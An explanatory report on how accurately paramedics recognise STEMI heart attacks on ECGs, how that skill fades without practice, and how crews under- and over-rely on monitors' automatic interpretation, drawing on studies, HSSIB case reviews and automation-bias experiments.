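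People's self-ratings are only a rough guide to their scores. In Ohio, 74% of paramedics were confident they could recognise a STEMI, but they were no more accurate than the rest. In Germany, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but self-ratings accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores (correlation 0.378). In Connecticut, paramedics who reported low confidence were much less accurate. A paramedic who feels unsure of a tracing probably has good reason to ask for help, but confidence is weak evidence that a reading is correct.

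### What quizzes leave out

Quizzes leave out the patient, which could raise or lower scores. On a real call, grey skin, sweating and crushing chest pain make a borderline tracing more suspicious, and a paramedic who is unsure can record a second ECG ten minutes later or ask a colleague. But quiz tracings are usually clean, so people taking a quiz don't have to decide whether a wobble in the baseline is a shiver or a heart injury, or deal with misplaced electrodes. Paper cases also lack the stress, fatigue and pressure from relatives and hospital staff that go with real calls, according to Washington University in St. Louis.

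The share of STEMIs among the tracings also affects how often a STEMI call is right. Three of the five Connecticut cases were STEMIs, compared with one or two in a hundred ambulance ECGs. About 90% of the paramedics' STEMI calls would be right in a quiz with that mix, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 11% would be right if 2% of the tracings were STEMIs.

However, because of the prevalence effect, paramedics would probably read tracings differently at the two rates. People taking a quiz also know that something is likely to be wrong with each tracing. At least eight of the nine German tracings were abnormal, so anyone who hesitated had good reason to look again. The Connecticut sensitivity of 92.6% is therefore best understood as the share of STEMIs that recently taught paramedics can recognise when they expect to find one. On an ordinary shift, they would probably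 miss more and raise fewer false alarms.

These quizzes mark answers against the accepted ECG diagnosis. They don't show whether paramedics would spot an occlusion myocardial infarction that doesn't meet the STEMI criteria. These are the cases where a newer AI tool's reading might differ most from the crew's.

### Readings of real patients

Studies of real calls avoid some of these problems, and their results are generally better. *Prehospital ECG Interpretation Methods for ST-Elevation MI Detection and Catheterization Laboratory Activation* (Alrawashdeh, Ihtoub and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which someone had to interpret the ECG during the call. Ambulance clinicians, who included some nurses and doctors, had 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity, compared with 73% and 97% for software and 72% and 98% for specialists who read transmitted tracings.

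Ambulance crews probably don't find far more STEMIs than the cardiologists and emergency physicians who advise them. The three sets of figures come from different studies, with different patients and different ways of confirming the diagnosis, so they can't be used to rank the three groups. The estimates for crews are also imprecise because they rest on five studies, with 95% confidence intervals of 80% to 98% for sensitivity and 74% to 99% for specificity.

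Two features of the studies probably raise the scores. In seven of the 36 studies in the whole review, the crews or specialists could see the software's printed diagnosis, so their readings were not truly unaided. In about a third, whoever made the final diagnosis knew what the first reader had concluded and may have been inclined to agree. In four of the studies, with 1,414 patients in total, every paramedic had also taken an ECG course shortly before the research began. Between 12% and 33% of the patients in those four studies had a STEMI.

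The largest of those four, *To transmit or not to transmit* (2012), shows how much accuracy figures can depend on which tracings researchers count. Crews sent a tracing to a physician if they thought it showed a STEMI. The researchers compared 380 transmitted tracings with 323 that crews had judged negative and found only one missed STEMI among the negatives, for a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 67.6%. But the negatives came from just two selected months, and the transmitted tracings probably came from a longer period. If that period was 20 months, scaling up the negatives to match would give 3,230 tracings with ten missed STEMIs. Sensitivity would then fall to about 96%, and specificity would rise to about 95%.

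Paramedics did worse in other real-world studies cited by Alalwan and colleagues, identifying 80% of heart attacks in Boston, 79% in Simcoe County, Canada, and 58% in Victoria, Australia. A well-trained crew with a patient in front of it probably recognises between 80% and 95% of STEMIs. That is about as good as the software, but this estimate comes from services that chose to study themselves, often after a course, and crews in other services may do much worse.

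### What research on disuse predicts

Psychologists have studied skill decay in many other occupations and in the laboratory. They usually train people, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. They express the loss as an effect size, d, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores differ. A d of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation.

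*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results on skill loss from 53 articles. The loss was tiny within a day of training (d = −0.1) and large after more than a year without practice (d = −1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long does worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more when researchers scored accuracy rather than speed. Reading an ECG is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so by this pattern it should fade faster than putting on the electrodes. Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's *Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2025), which reviews a much larger body of research, also found that skills decline with disuse. The rate depended on the task and on how researchers measured performance,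 so an average across all skills is a poor forecast for any one of them.

Retention also depends on how thoroughly people learned the skill. In a 1992 meta-analysis, James Driskell, Ruth Willis and Carolyn Copper examined overlearning, which means continuing to practise after the first correct performance. People who had overlearned remembered more, but the researchers estimated that half of this advantage was gone after about three weeks. A paramedic who has read 200 STEMI tracings in training should therefore start with more skill than one who has read 20, but neither can count on keeping that skill for years without practice.

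It isn't clear how much of this applies to paramedics, because they never stop using ECGs altogether. A paramedic who records one on most shifts keeps practising how to find the baseline, measure the ST segment and recognise a normal tracing, but the knowledge of what a STEMI or a mimic looks like goes unused. *Significant benefits of new communication technology for time delay management* puts the interval between suspected STEMIs at one to two months for an individual paramedic. At the Los Angeles rate of about 3.7 confirmed STEMIs a year, the average gap would be a little over three months. Because cases arrive at random, a paramedic would have a 16% chance of seeing none in any six months. Gaps for particular types would be much longer. If one STEMI in ten were purely lateral, the type that half the Ohio paramedics missed, a paramedic would see one every two or three years.

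In the German survey, paramedics who had attended an ECG course within the past six months averaged 69.0% on the quiz, and those who had never attended one since qualifying averaged 58.2%. The gap of nearly 11 points is a little under half a standard deviation. A loss as large as the one Arthur and colleagues found after a year of disuse would have been about 33 points. The comparison is crude, since the quiz included common rhythms that paramedics see every week, but it suggests that ordinary work preserves much of the general skill.

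### Retests and time since training

Measuring fading directly requires testing paramedics at the end of a course and again months later, with no extra practice in between. Very little research does this. First-year paramedic students read tracings more accurately after a structured talk on STEMI from an emergency physician, and they still read them well five months later. That is encouraging, but the students may have met the same material again in other classes. The Connecticut paramedics also scored well four months after a lecture, but they were not tested straight after it, so their scores may have fallen from a higher level.

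The longest follow-up has the same problem. Whitbread, Leah and colleagues compared seven UK paramedics with two cardiologists 12 months after a two-day ECG course. A single test at 12 months can show whether paramedics are good enough, but not how much they have forgotten. With only seven paramedics, even a serious decline could go unnoticed.

Most of the remaining evidence compares different people at a single point in time. Among the German paramedics, longer gaps since the last course were associated with slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.097), but the link was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running multiple statistical tests. Even a significant link could have arisen because people who like ECGs sign up for ECG courses. In Ohio, where 69% of the paramedics had trained within the past year, accuracy was unrelated to training. Gerhard and colleagues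 still recommend a course at least once a year, saying that knowledge from training seems to fade after about 12 months. That is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that 12 months is better than six or 18.

Longer-serving paramedics don't seem to read ECGs better than newer ones, so experience alone may not maintain the skill. German paramedics in their first year averaged 68.0%, while those with more than 20 years of service averaged 57.7%. The trend across all the experience groups was weak enough to be due to chance, and it may reflect differences in training rather than fading skill. Germany has changed how paramedics qualify, and many longer-serving staff reached the present grade through a supplementary exam after at most 80 hours of preparation. The studies in Ohio, Connecticut and Iran also found no clear relation between experience and accuracy.

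Years of service are probably a poor measure of how well a paramedic reads ECGs. A paramedic who reads thousands of normal tracings over ten years, but sees only a few dozen STEMIs and seldom hears what the hospital found, gets plenty of repetition but little chance to correct mistakes. Recent cases might matter more than total years, but only the research on cardiac arrest has counted them, not the ECG studies.

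### What happens after months without a cardiac arrest

After counting resuscitations per paramedic in Victoria, Dyson, Bray and colleagues examined whether those counts were related to survival. *Paramedic Exposure to Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Resuscitation Is Associated With Patient Survival* (2016) covers about 21,000 attempted resuscitations between 2003 and 2012. For each one, the researchers counted how many others each paramedic on the scene had attended in the previous three years, took the team's median, and noted whether the patient left hospital alive.

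| Team's median number of cases in the past three years | Patients who survived | Adjusted odds of survival (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 7% | 1 (reference group) |
| More than 6, up to 11 | 12% | 1.26 (1.04–1.54) |
| More than 11, up to 17 | 14% | 1.29 (1.04–1.59) |
| More than 17 | 17% | 1.50 (1.22–1.86) |

The last column compares each group's odds of survival with the reference group's, after adjusting for other known influences. An odds ratio of 1.50 would raise a patient's chance of survival from 7% to about 10%.

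Patients also had lower odds of survival if their team had not attended a resuscitation for six months than if it had attended one within the past month (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.91). For a patient with a 12% chance of survival, that would mean a chance of about 9%. Years of service again made no clear difference. Compared with teams whose members had a median of five years of service or less, more experienced teams had adjusted odds ratios for survival between 1.09 and 1.17, and all the confidence intervals included 1.

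This is what one would expect if recent practice maintains a skill and time in the job does not. But the study found only an association, and busy paramedics also tend to work in cities, where ambulances arrive sooner and specialist hospitals are closer. The raw survival rates of 7% and 17% correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.7, which fell to 1.50 after adjustment for such factors. Since the measured factors explained that much, unmeasured ones may explain some of the remaining association.

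Paramedics with more exposure were also less likely to attempt resuscitation, possibly because they had become better at recognising patients who were beyond help. If so, the patients they did treat had better chances to begin with, and their survival rate would be higher even if every team performed identically.

Tuttle and Hubble (2018), in *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume*, looked for the same relation in North Carolina among 6,405 adults whose collapse someone had witnessed. They counted the arrests the lead paramedic had attended in the previous five years, in any role. Patients were more likely to regain a pulse, even briefly, if that number was 15 or more, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.21. Because about half of all the patients regained a pulse, this 21% increase in the odds corresponds to a rise in the chance from roughly 46% to 51%. That is a relative increase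 of about 10%, although the paper describes it as "21% more likely".

Tuttle and Hubble chose the threshold of 15 after they saw the success rate level off at about that number in the same data, which tends to make a difference look larger than it would in new patients. They found little that the experienced paramedics did differently. Both groups took about the same time to give the first shock and to secure the airway, and the experienced group was only 43 seconds faster with the first dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The study did not follow patients to hospital discharge, so it can't show whether more of them survived.

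The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which reviews the evidence behind resuscitation guidelines, regards this research as weak. Bray, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *EMS Experience and Exposure to OHCA (EIT)*, reviewed seven studies for the committee and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, because confounding (other differences between the groups) could have affected every result. Two smaller studies found no link between exposure and survival to discharge, but they did not adjust for other factors. Bray and Finn declared that they had helped to write the Victorian study, and the review did not favour it. The review still suggested that ambulance services track how often their staff attend resuscitations and try to put someone with recent experience on each team. ILCOR's *EIT 2025 Supplementary Table S1* (2025) still lists how much exposure is enough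 as a gap in the evidence.

### Would ECG reading fade in the same way?

The six-month figure agrees with other evidence on resuscitation, since Tuttle and Hubble note that advanced life support skills fade over a similar period after a course. But it may not apply to ECGs, because reading them makes different demands on a paramedic than resuscitation does.

Resuscitation is partly physical work that a team does quickly and in a set order. Tuttle and Hubble describe a study by Gold and Eisenberg in King County, Washington, that separated the paramedic who led the resuscitation from the one who carried out the procedures. The odds of survival were about 2% higher for each extra year of service by the paramedic doing the procedures, but the leader's years of service had no relation to survival. Gold and Eisenberg suggested that the leader mostly follows a protocol, while the other paramedic's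 manual skills improve with experience. If they are right, much of what a team loses in six months without a case may be speed, dexterity and coordination, which do little to help a paramedic decide whether an ST segment is abnormal.

ECG reading could fade faster than resuscitation skills, because disuse generally harms accurate judgement more than physical skill. Feedback on ECG reading is also poorer, because a paramedic who misreads a tracing may never find out, whereas a resuscitation team can see within minutes whether the pulse has returned. But paramedics handle ECGs on most shifts and attend only one or two resuscitations a year. They can also check a tracing against STEMI thresholds on a card, and a card can't give the same help with a difficult airway.

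Some parts of the skill may well fade faster than others. Measuring the ST segment and comparing it with a threshold is simple, and paramedics can practise it on every tracing if they take the measurement. Telling a heart attack from thickened heart muscle or a bundle branch block depends on remembering shapes that turn up less often, and a lateral STEMI may show only a slight rise in a few leads. The Ohio paramedics read these tracings worst, even though most had trained within the year, so an out-of-practice paramedic would probably get them wrong first. A yearly test built around an obvious inferior STEMI, which 96% of the Ohio paramedics recognised, would detect very little of that loss.

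## What happens when the crew and the ECG machine disagree?

A paramedic who is out of practice with difficult tracings still has a second opinion, because the monitor prints its own interpretation of the ECG. In its October 2025 report on the diagnosis of STEMI, HSSIB described three patients who died after ambulance crews missed their heart attacks. In two of the cases the software had flagged the ECG as abnormal, and in the third the software was switched off. HSSIB took these accounts from a coroner's report and the ambulance trusts' own inquiries, and did not investigate the deaths itself.

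### Three missed heart attacks

A 29-year-old woman called an ambulance in January 2023 because she was vomiting and had chest and arm pain. The coroner's report, *Lauren Smith* (Lees, 2023), lists three abnormalities on her ECG. Leads V1 to V3 showed pathological Q waves, deep downward strokes at the start of the main spike that can mean heart muscle has died. The ST segment was raised in V2. The main spike also pointed upwards in lead aVR, where it normally points down. The monitor reported an "anterior infarct", a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. The paramedic and the technician told her that her ECG was normal, and she decided not to go to hospital. Several hours later she was in cardiac arrest, and the post-mortem found a clot in the artery that supplies the front of the heart.

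The ST segment was raised in only one lead, so the tracing did not meet the STEMI criteria, which require it in two neighbouring leads. A crew that checked only those criteria could have measured everything correctly and still missed the heart attack. The Q waves were the better clue, but both crew members told the inquest that they had never heard of pathological Q waves. Neither had recognised the raised ST segment either, so they could not check the machine's statement against the tracing.

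In its reply to the coroner, the crew's employer, West Midlands Ambulance Service (2023), accepted that under its existing policy the patient should have gone to hospital. It also described the crew's training. The paramedic, whose role included training colleagues, had attended a one-hour refresher on heart attacks, ECGs and the monitor's analysis four months before the death, and the technician had attended one seven months before it. In August 2020 the technician had also scored 92.5% on an ECG test that covered Q waves and ST elevation. She may have forgotten what she knew then, or the test may have required little understanding. HSSIB says both crew members had over eight years' experience, but the coroner gave that figure only for the paramedic, and the technician took the course for her role in 2020.

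The evidence doesn't show that this crew distrusted the machine. Lees wrote that neither of them appeared to have "noted or acted upon" the monitor's report. They may have read it and dismissed it, or never read it. A more accurate algorithm might persuade a crew to take warnings seriously, but it wouldn't help if they didn't read them.

The crew's distrust of the software is much clearer in the case of the 85-year-old woman. She had felt sick for two hours and vomited once, but had no chest pain and was moving around the house. The software reported an abnormal cardiac finding. The crew documented no abnormalities and left her at home with advice to call again if she got worse. She died of a heart attack that afternoon. According to the trust's report, the crew had seen the finding but thought it did not fit her symptoms. They also doubted the software because patient movement and other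 interference had produced wrong readings on earlier calls.

Nobody had entered her age and sex, so the software analysed her as a man over 40. This was a flaw in the reading, but probably a poor reason to dismiss it. The male profile has higher thresholds in V2 and V3, so the software is less likely to report a STEMI when it analyses a woman as a man. If her warning concerned the ST segment, it would probably have appeared under the correct profile too. But HSSIB doesn't say which abnormality the software found, and other rules may depend on age and sex in different ways.

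The 33-year-old man had chest pain, was vomiting and looked anxious and clammy. He told the crew that he had run out of his anxiety medication two days earlier and had felt like this before when he stopped taking it. The crew, a newly qualified paramedic and a technician, recorded an ECG on a monitor without active automatic interpretation and read it as sinus tachycardia, a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. Sinus tachycardia describes only the rhythm, so a patient can have it and a STEMI at the same time. They took him to the local emergency department, where a consultant recognised the STEMI. He went into cardiac arrest before the hospital could arrange a transfer, and died.

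In all three cases the crew had another explanation for the symptoms, or a reason to think a heart attack unlikely: the patient's youth, a known illness, the absence of chest pain. A crew with that first impression may discount a printed warning. The trust that treated the 33-year-old man suggested adding recognition software to its monitors to reduce human error, but the other two deaths show that a crew with the software can make the same mistake.

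### What the software printed in nine missed STEMIs

HSSIB also reviewed nine investigations by ambulance trusts into missed STEMIs. The software had reported "STEMI" in only one of them and some other abnormality in the other eight. The report gives the outcomes of nine serious incidents, apparently the same ones. Crews took five patients to an emergency department instead of a PPCI centre, which contributed to two deaths. They left the other four at home, where two died, and a third died later on the way to a PPCI centre.

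None of the nine crews had been misled by a printout that called the ECG normal. But "some abnormality" is a weak warning, because software prints such statements on many tracings that show no heart attack. Suppose it reports some abnormality on every STEMI and on half of all other tracings. If 2% of patients have a STEMI, such a statement raises the chance of one from 2% to about 4%. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the printed word "STEMI" raised it to 27%. A crew that disregards a vague statement therefore ignores much less evidence than one that disregards "STEMI".

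Older research found the same vagueness. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on 200 ambulance ECGs, half of which showed a STEMI. The software identified 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms. For the 42 it missed, its most common statements were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". The first is a reason to fix the electrodes and record the ECG again, but a busy crew could take either statement to mean that the software had found nothing important.

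In one of the nine cases, the crew clearly disagreed with a reading of "STEMI", and under-reliance describes that case well. In the other eight, the software's output suggested a problem without naming it, so poor wording may be as much to blame as the crews' distrust.

### Why crews distrust the software

Most of the reasons crews give for distrusting the machine are real faults in the software or its inputs. Artefact is the most familiar. Crews often get a shaky tracing even after asking patients to lie still, and one manufacturer that investigated its monitor's false alarms told HSSIB that artefact was the main cause. In a small French study, *Assessment of the Technical Interpretability of Prehospital ECGs*, 16 of 118 ambulance recordings showed interference, and 31 failed the researchers' overall technical standard.

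Placing the limb electrodes on the torso causes errors that are harder to see, because the tracing can look clean. Developers built the algorithms from recordings with those electrodes on the wrists and ankles. Leaving the age and sex fields blank causes similar errors. Some monitors don't prompt for them, and one paramedic told investigators that they didn't affect the result. Crews who skip the fields therefore cause some of the errors that are later blamed on the software.

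The wording adds to the problem. One manufacturer's guide lists 12 pages of possible statements, and monitors use terms that British paramedics don't always use, because no manufacturer had designed its monitor specifically for the UK. Monitors also signal a STEMI in different ways. One prints it in bold, another prints it in capitals, and some flash a light and sound an alert. Someone who moves to another ambulance service may have to learn new signals.

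Improvements to ECG algorithms are slow to reach ambulances. An algorithm that is about 40 years old is not necessarily bad, but it will keep making the same mistakes if nobody updates it. A second manufacturer was collecting examples of false alarms and misses to improve its algorithm, but planned to put the changes only into its next device, because altering the old one would require new regulatory approval. A third could send software updates to monitors already in use. Ambulance services could favour better algorithms when buying monitors, but one trust's scoring sheet had 17 categories, with at least six for physical attributes such as size and weight and only one for all the clinical ECG functions. NHS Supply Chain, through which most English ambulance services buy equipment, told HSSIB in February 2026 that it would put revised specifications into a purchasing framework due in August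 2027.

Manufacturers' accuracy figures, with sensitivities from 77% upwards, look better than the evidence above would suggest. These figures depend a lot on which tracings the manufacturers count, as ZOLL's *Inovise 12L Interpretive Algorithm Statement of Validation and Accuracy* shows. ZOLL tested its software on one set of tracings that included conditions known to distort the ST segment, such as bundle branch block and thickened heart muscle, and on another set without them.

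| Type of heart attack on the ECG | Sensitivity, distorting conditions included | Sensitivity, distorting conditions excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the STEMI criteria | 77% (359 ECGs) | 89% (193 ECGs) |
| Borderline: clearly abnormal, but short of the criteria | 37% (97 ECGs) | 47% (45 ECGs) |
| Minimal ST elevation | 19% (88 ECGs) | 23% (44 ECGs) |

The borderline figures match those that HSSIB quotes for an unnamed algorithm. The company's definition of borderline includes tracings with ST elevation in combinations of leads that the guidelines don't recognise. The 29-year-old woman's ECG seems to fit that description. If so, her monitor, which ran the company's software, correctly flagged a kind of tracing that the software misses more than half the time.

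ZOLL also reports that 97% of the software's STEMI alarms were correct. But 19% of the tracings in that test showed a STEMI, roughly ten times the share in ordinary ambulance work. If 2% of patients had a STEMI, and sensitivity and specificity stayed at 77% and 99%, only about 61% of alarms would be correct.

These figures also cover only heart attacks, but crews see everything the software prints. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, compared one machine's full statements with cardiologists' readings for 526 Polish patients and found at least one error in about 39% of the tracings, and in 46% of those from people aged 60 or over. Many errors concerned the heart's rhythm or electrical conduction. This was a different device, and the patients were not in ambulances. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated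 ECG interpretations*, hospital doctors changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings. A paramedic who has seen a machine mistake a pacemaker for an abnormal rhythm may well doubt it when it reports a heart attack, even if it is much better at detecting heart attacks.

Some of the distrust is taught. Most of the British doctors Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed did not trust ECG software, and several said their teachers had told them to ignore it or not to rely on it. English crews report similar advice, so a new paramedic may learn to disregard the printout before seeing any of its errors.

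Experience with false alarms can also teach paramedics to dismiss alarms they should act on. When most STEMI alarms are false, as in the example of 1,000 patients, a paramedic who expects each one to be wrong will usually be right. But even then, an alarm can be a good reason to repeat the ECG, ask for advice or take the patient to hospital.

### How far can incident reports be trusted?

The cases HSSIB collected suggest that the danger is crews relying too little on the machine, and in the case of the 85-year-old woman, the crew distrusted it because of real errors it had made. But incident reports over-represent cases in which patients were harmed. HSSIB searched the national database of serious incidents from January 2022 to January 2024 and found 52 that involved ECGs. The patient had died in 40 of them, and 30 involved a known or suspected STEMI.

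A rough comparison suggests that most misses never reach the database. According to *The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation* (Pilbery, Teare and colleagues, 2015), over 18,000 patients in England, Wales and Belfast reached hospital by ambulance in 2013/14 and had a blocked artery reopened after a STEMI. If crews had at first missed 5% of such patients, a low estimate given the evidence about unaided reading, they would have missed about 1,800 in two years. Thirty incidents would be less than 2% of that number. The years and areas differ, but not by enough to explain the difference.

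Unreported cases probably differ from the reported ones. When a crew overrules a correct warning and the patient dies, the printout is evidence against them and makes an investigation more likely. If the crew and the software both miss a heart attack, there is no such evidence, and the death may look unavoidable. That alone could explain why none of the nine printouts labelled the ECG normal, although crews told HSSIB that this happens.

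Too much trust in the software would be even harder to notice. A crew that believes a false "STEMI" calls in the heart attack team unnecessarily, but the patient usually comes to no serious harm and nobody files an incident report. HSSIB found that about half of all activations at some NHS trusts were false. It didn't report how many began with a wrong printout, so they could reflect misplaced trust in the software, misreadings by the crew, or deliberate caution.

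Pilbery and colleagues tested both kinds of error in a small online experiment. Each UK paramedic judged 12 ambulance ECGs, with 60 seconds for each, and judged the same 12 again at least two weeks later. Each tracing showed either a STEMI or a mimic. The paramedics saw the software's message for each tracing on one occasion but not the other, and the message was wrong for half of the tracings. The 150 paramedics who finished gave 1,800 pairs of answers.

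| Software's message | Correct answers, message hidden | Correct answers, message visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84% (758 of 900) | 87% (785 of 900) |
| Wrong | 77% (690 of 900) | 71% (639 of 900) |

When the software's message was wrong, paramedics' odds of a correct answer fell by about 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). That would not have happened if they had ignored the software, as many say they do. The benefit of correct messages was less certain (odds ratio 1.80, confidence interval 0.84 to 4.91).

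Paramedics in the same data also sometimes under-relied on the software. When its message was hidden, they misread 142 tracings that the software had read correctly. With the message visible, they got 80 of those right and still misread 62. When the software was wrong, they went from a correct answer without the message to an incorrect one with it in 128 of 690 cases. Some of these changes were due to chance, because people often answer differently the second time. For instance, paramedics did worse in 53 cases when they could see a correct message.

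So the same group of paramedics sometimes rejected good advice and sometimes accepted bad advice. HSSIB's cases prove that under-reliance can kill, but they can't show that it is more common than over-reliance, or even that paramedics who say they distrust the software are unaffected by it. The experiment was also limited because the participants were volunteers, they had no patient to examine, and the software was wrong half the time, which is much worse than the software on real monitors. Pilbery and colleagues designed it as a pilot for a larger trial.

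### Should ambulance services switch it off?

Some crew members and organisations told HSSIB that they wanted auto-interpretation switched off, and they have a reasonable case. The software gives crews a second reading to consider on an already busy call, and it performs worst on the borderline tracings where they most want help. Its vague statements can distract crews without informing them, and in the experiment, wrong messages led paramedics to misread tracings they would otherwise have read correctly. Crews might also look at the tracing more carefully if they had to rely on their own reading.

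Yet a service that switches off the software's messages also loses the correct warnings. In the experiment, correct messages produced 27 more right answers per 900 readings, and wrong messages produced 51 fewer. Those figures roughly imply that the messages would do more good than harm if the software were right on more than about 65% of tracings as hard as those in the experiment. Software is right far more often than that across all ambulance ECGs, but most of those are easy. Nobody seems to know its accuracy on the mixture of STEMIs and mimics that paramedics find hard. The gain from correct messages may also have been due to chance.

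A second opinion is most useful when the two readers make different mistakes. Paramedics who could not see the software's messages correctly read 77% of the tracings it had misread and 84% of the others. Paramedics and the software therefore have trouble with some of the same tracings, but the paramedics did not repeat most of the software's mistakes. The software might have helped the crew who saw the 33-year-old man. By the manufacturers' figures, it would have had a good chance of flagging a STEMI that met the criteria, although the crew might have put that warning down to anxiety too.

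According to *Diagnostic ability of a computer algorithm to identify prehospital STEMI* (2022), Ambulance Victoria in Australia told its ordinary paramedics to treat the patient for a STEMI whenever the monitor reported one, even if they read the ECG differently. These paramedics had received about four hours' training on 12-lead ECGs. Senior paramedics could overrule the monitor. This rule stops ordinary crews from dismissing a correct alarm, but it doesn't help when the software misses a heart attack.

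The Victorian results are hard to interpret. Researchers could match only 765 of 5,269 suspected STEMIs with hospital records, and 88.9% of the matched patients had a STEMI, but senior paramedics told the lead author that the machine was wrong more often than it was right. These could both be true, because false alarms that senior paramedics cancelled before anyone transmitted the ECG never entered the database, and hospitals may not have reported patients whose ECGs their cardiologists rejected immediately. The researchers treated the 88.9% as support for the manufacturer's claimed sensitivity of 89%, but it is closer to a positive predictive value. They could not calculate sensitivity because they had no record of the STEMIs that the software missed.

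The evidence weakly favours leaving the software on. Switching it off would prevent errors that are mostly false alarms or small shifts in judgement, but it would also remove warnings about heart attacks that crews have overlooked. Services could reduce the harm by having crews read the tracing before the printout, as many English paramedics say they already do.

Crews also need to know what to do when their reading and the printout conflict. West Midlands had a policy for this, but the crew did not apply it. Taking every patient with a reported abnormality to hospital would be unworkable if the software prints one on a large share of tracings. A short list of responses would be easier to follow. A crew that disagrees with "STEMI" or "acute infarct" would repeat the ECG and get a second opinion before leaving the patient at home. A crew that sees "data quality prohibits interpretation" would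 fix the electrodes and record again.

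## How often do clinicians follow a machine that is wrong?

A rule for settling disagreements with the machine helps only if the crew notices the disagreement. A paramedic who reads "normal ECG" before looking at the tracing may never form an opinion that could conflict with it. In the experiments that compared the same kind of ECG reading with and without a wrong printout, the printout lowered the share of correct readings by six to nine percentage points. Effects in breast screening were much larger. In everyday practice, doctors have left 15% to 47% of the software's errors in identifying heart rhythms uncorrected.

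### How a wrong output gets past a person

People who have been given an answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A paramedic who has just read "anterior infarct" expects a raised ST segment in the leads on the front of the chest. A slight rise that would otherwise have seemed harmless now seems to fit the diagnosis.

Once the paramedic has found something that agrees with the printout, there seems little reason to check the remaining leads or ask whether the patient was shivering, so the search for contrary evidence stops early. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues on the same problem in aviation. They argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for more information or think hard about what they already have.

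Long experience with a reliable machine also changes what people focus on. In the Los Angeles recordings, only about one in 924 "no STEMI" printouts was wrong, so a busy paramedic soon learns that they can put off reading the tracing.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished automation complacency, which affects how closely people monitor a machine, from automation bias, which affects what they decide. Bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on attention. Someone can look directly at evidence that contradicts the machine and still not take it in. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice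 and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people missed more of an automatic system's failures when they had other tasks to do. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. An ambulance monitor resembles the system with constant reliability, and its user always has other things to do.

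The distinction affects what a service should do. Having a second crew member take over other tasks could give a complacent paramedic time to look at the tracing. It would help less if the paramedic had looked carefully with the wrong diagnosis already in mind.

### What a wrong printout does to an ECG reading

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports one of the first controlled tests. Thirty hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) read 23 ECGs, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. A correct interpretation raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%, and a wrong one lowered it from 57% to 48%, according to the summary in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019).

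The nine-point fall could be due to chance, but a second comparison in the same experiment gives stronger evidence. Residents gave the computer's wrong answer about 68% of the time when they could see it and about 35% of the time when they could not. So roughly half of those who agreed with a wrong printout would have made the same mistake anyway. Agreement with a wrong machine is therefore a poor measure of automation bias unless researchers also test how people read the same tracings without the printout.

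*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment at a hospital in Brno in the Czech Republic. Fifteen junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties read the same 100 ECGs three times, at least four weeks apart. They read them once with no suggested diagnosis, once with a single suggestion that was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, and once with four suggestions, one of which was right. The cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7% of the wrong single suggestions and the other trainees with 42.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both groups agreed with nearly 90% of the correct single suggestions.

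Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, apparently analysed the same 9,000 readings, so the two papers count as one experiment. They report that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. These figures probably compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. In the earlier analysis, the odds of a correct answer were only 1.4 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one. If unaided accuracy were 55%, a wrong suggestion would lower it to about 47%, similar to the fall in Tsai's experiment.

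The trainees had some sense of when a suggestion was wrong. When they answered correctly despite a wrong suggestion, they rated their confidence slightly lower than when the suggestion had been correct (7.8 against 8.4 out of 10 for the cardiology group). But confidence was only weakly related to accuracy throughout, so a trainee who rechecked only when in doubt would have missed many errors.

Only one experiment of this kind seems to have tested paramedics, the online test by Pilbery and colleagues. Wrong messages lowered accuracy from 77% to 71%. Accuracy on these tracings varied little between paramedics, which suggests that the effect did not come from a few unusually trusting people. The test was a pilot for a larger trial, which does not seem to have followed.

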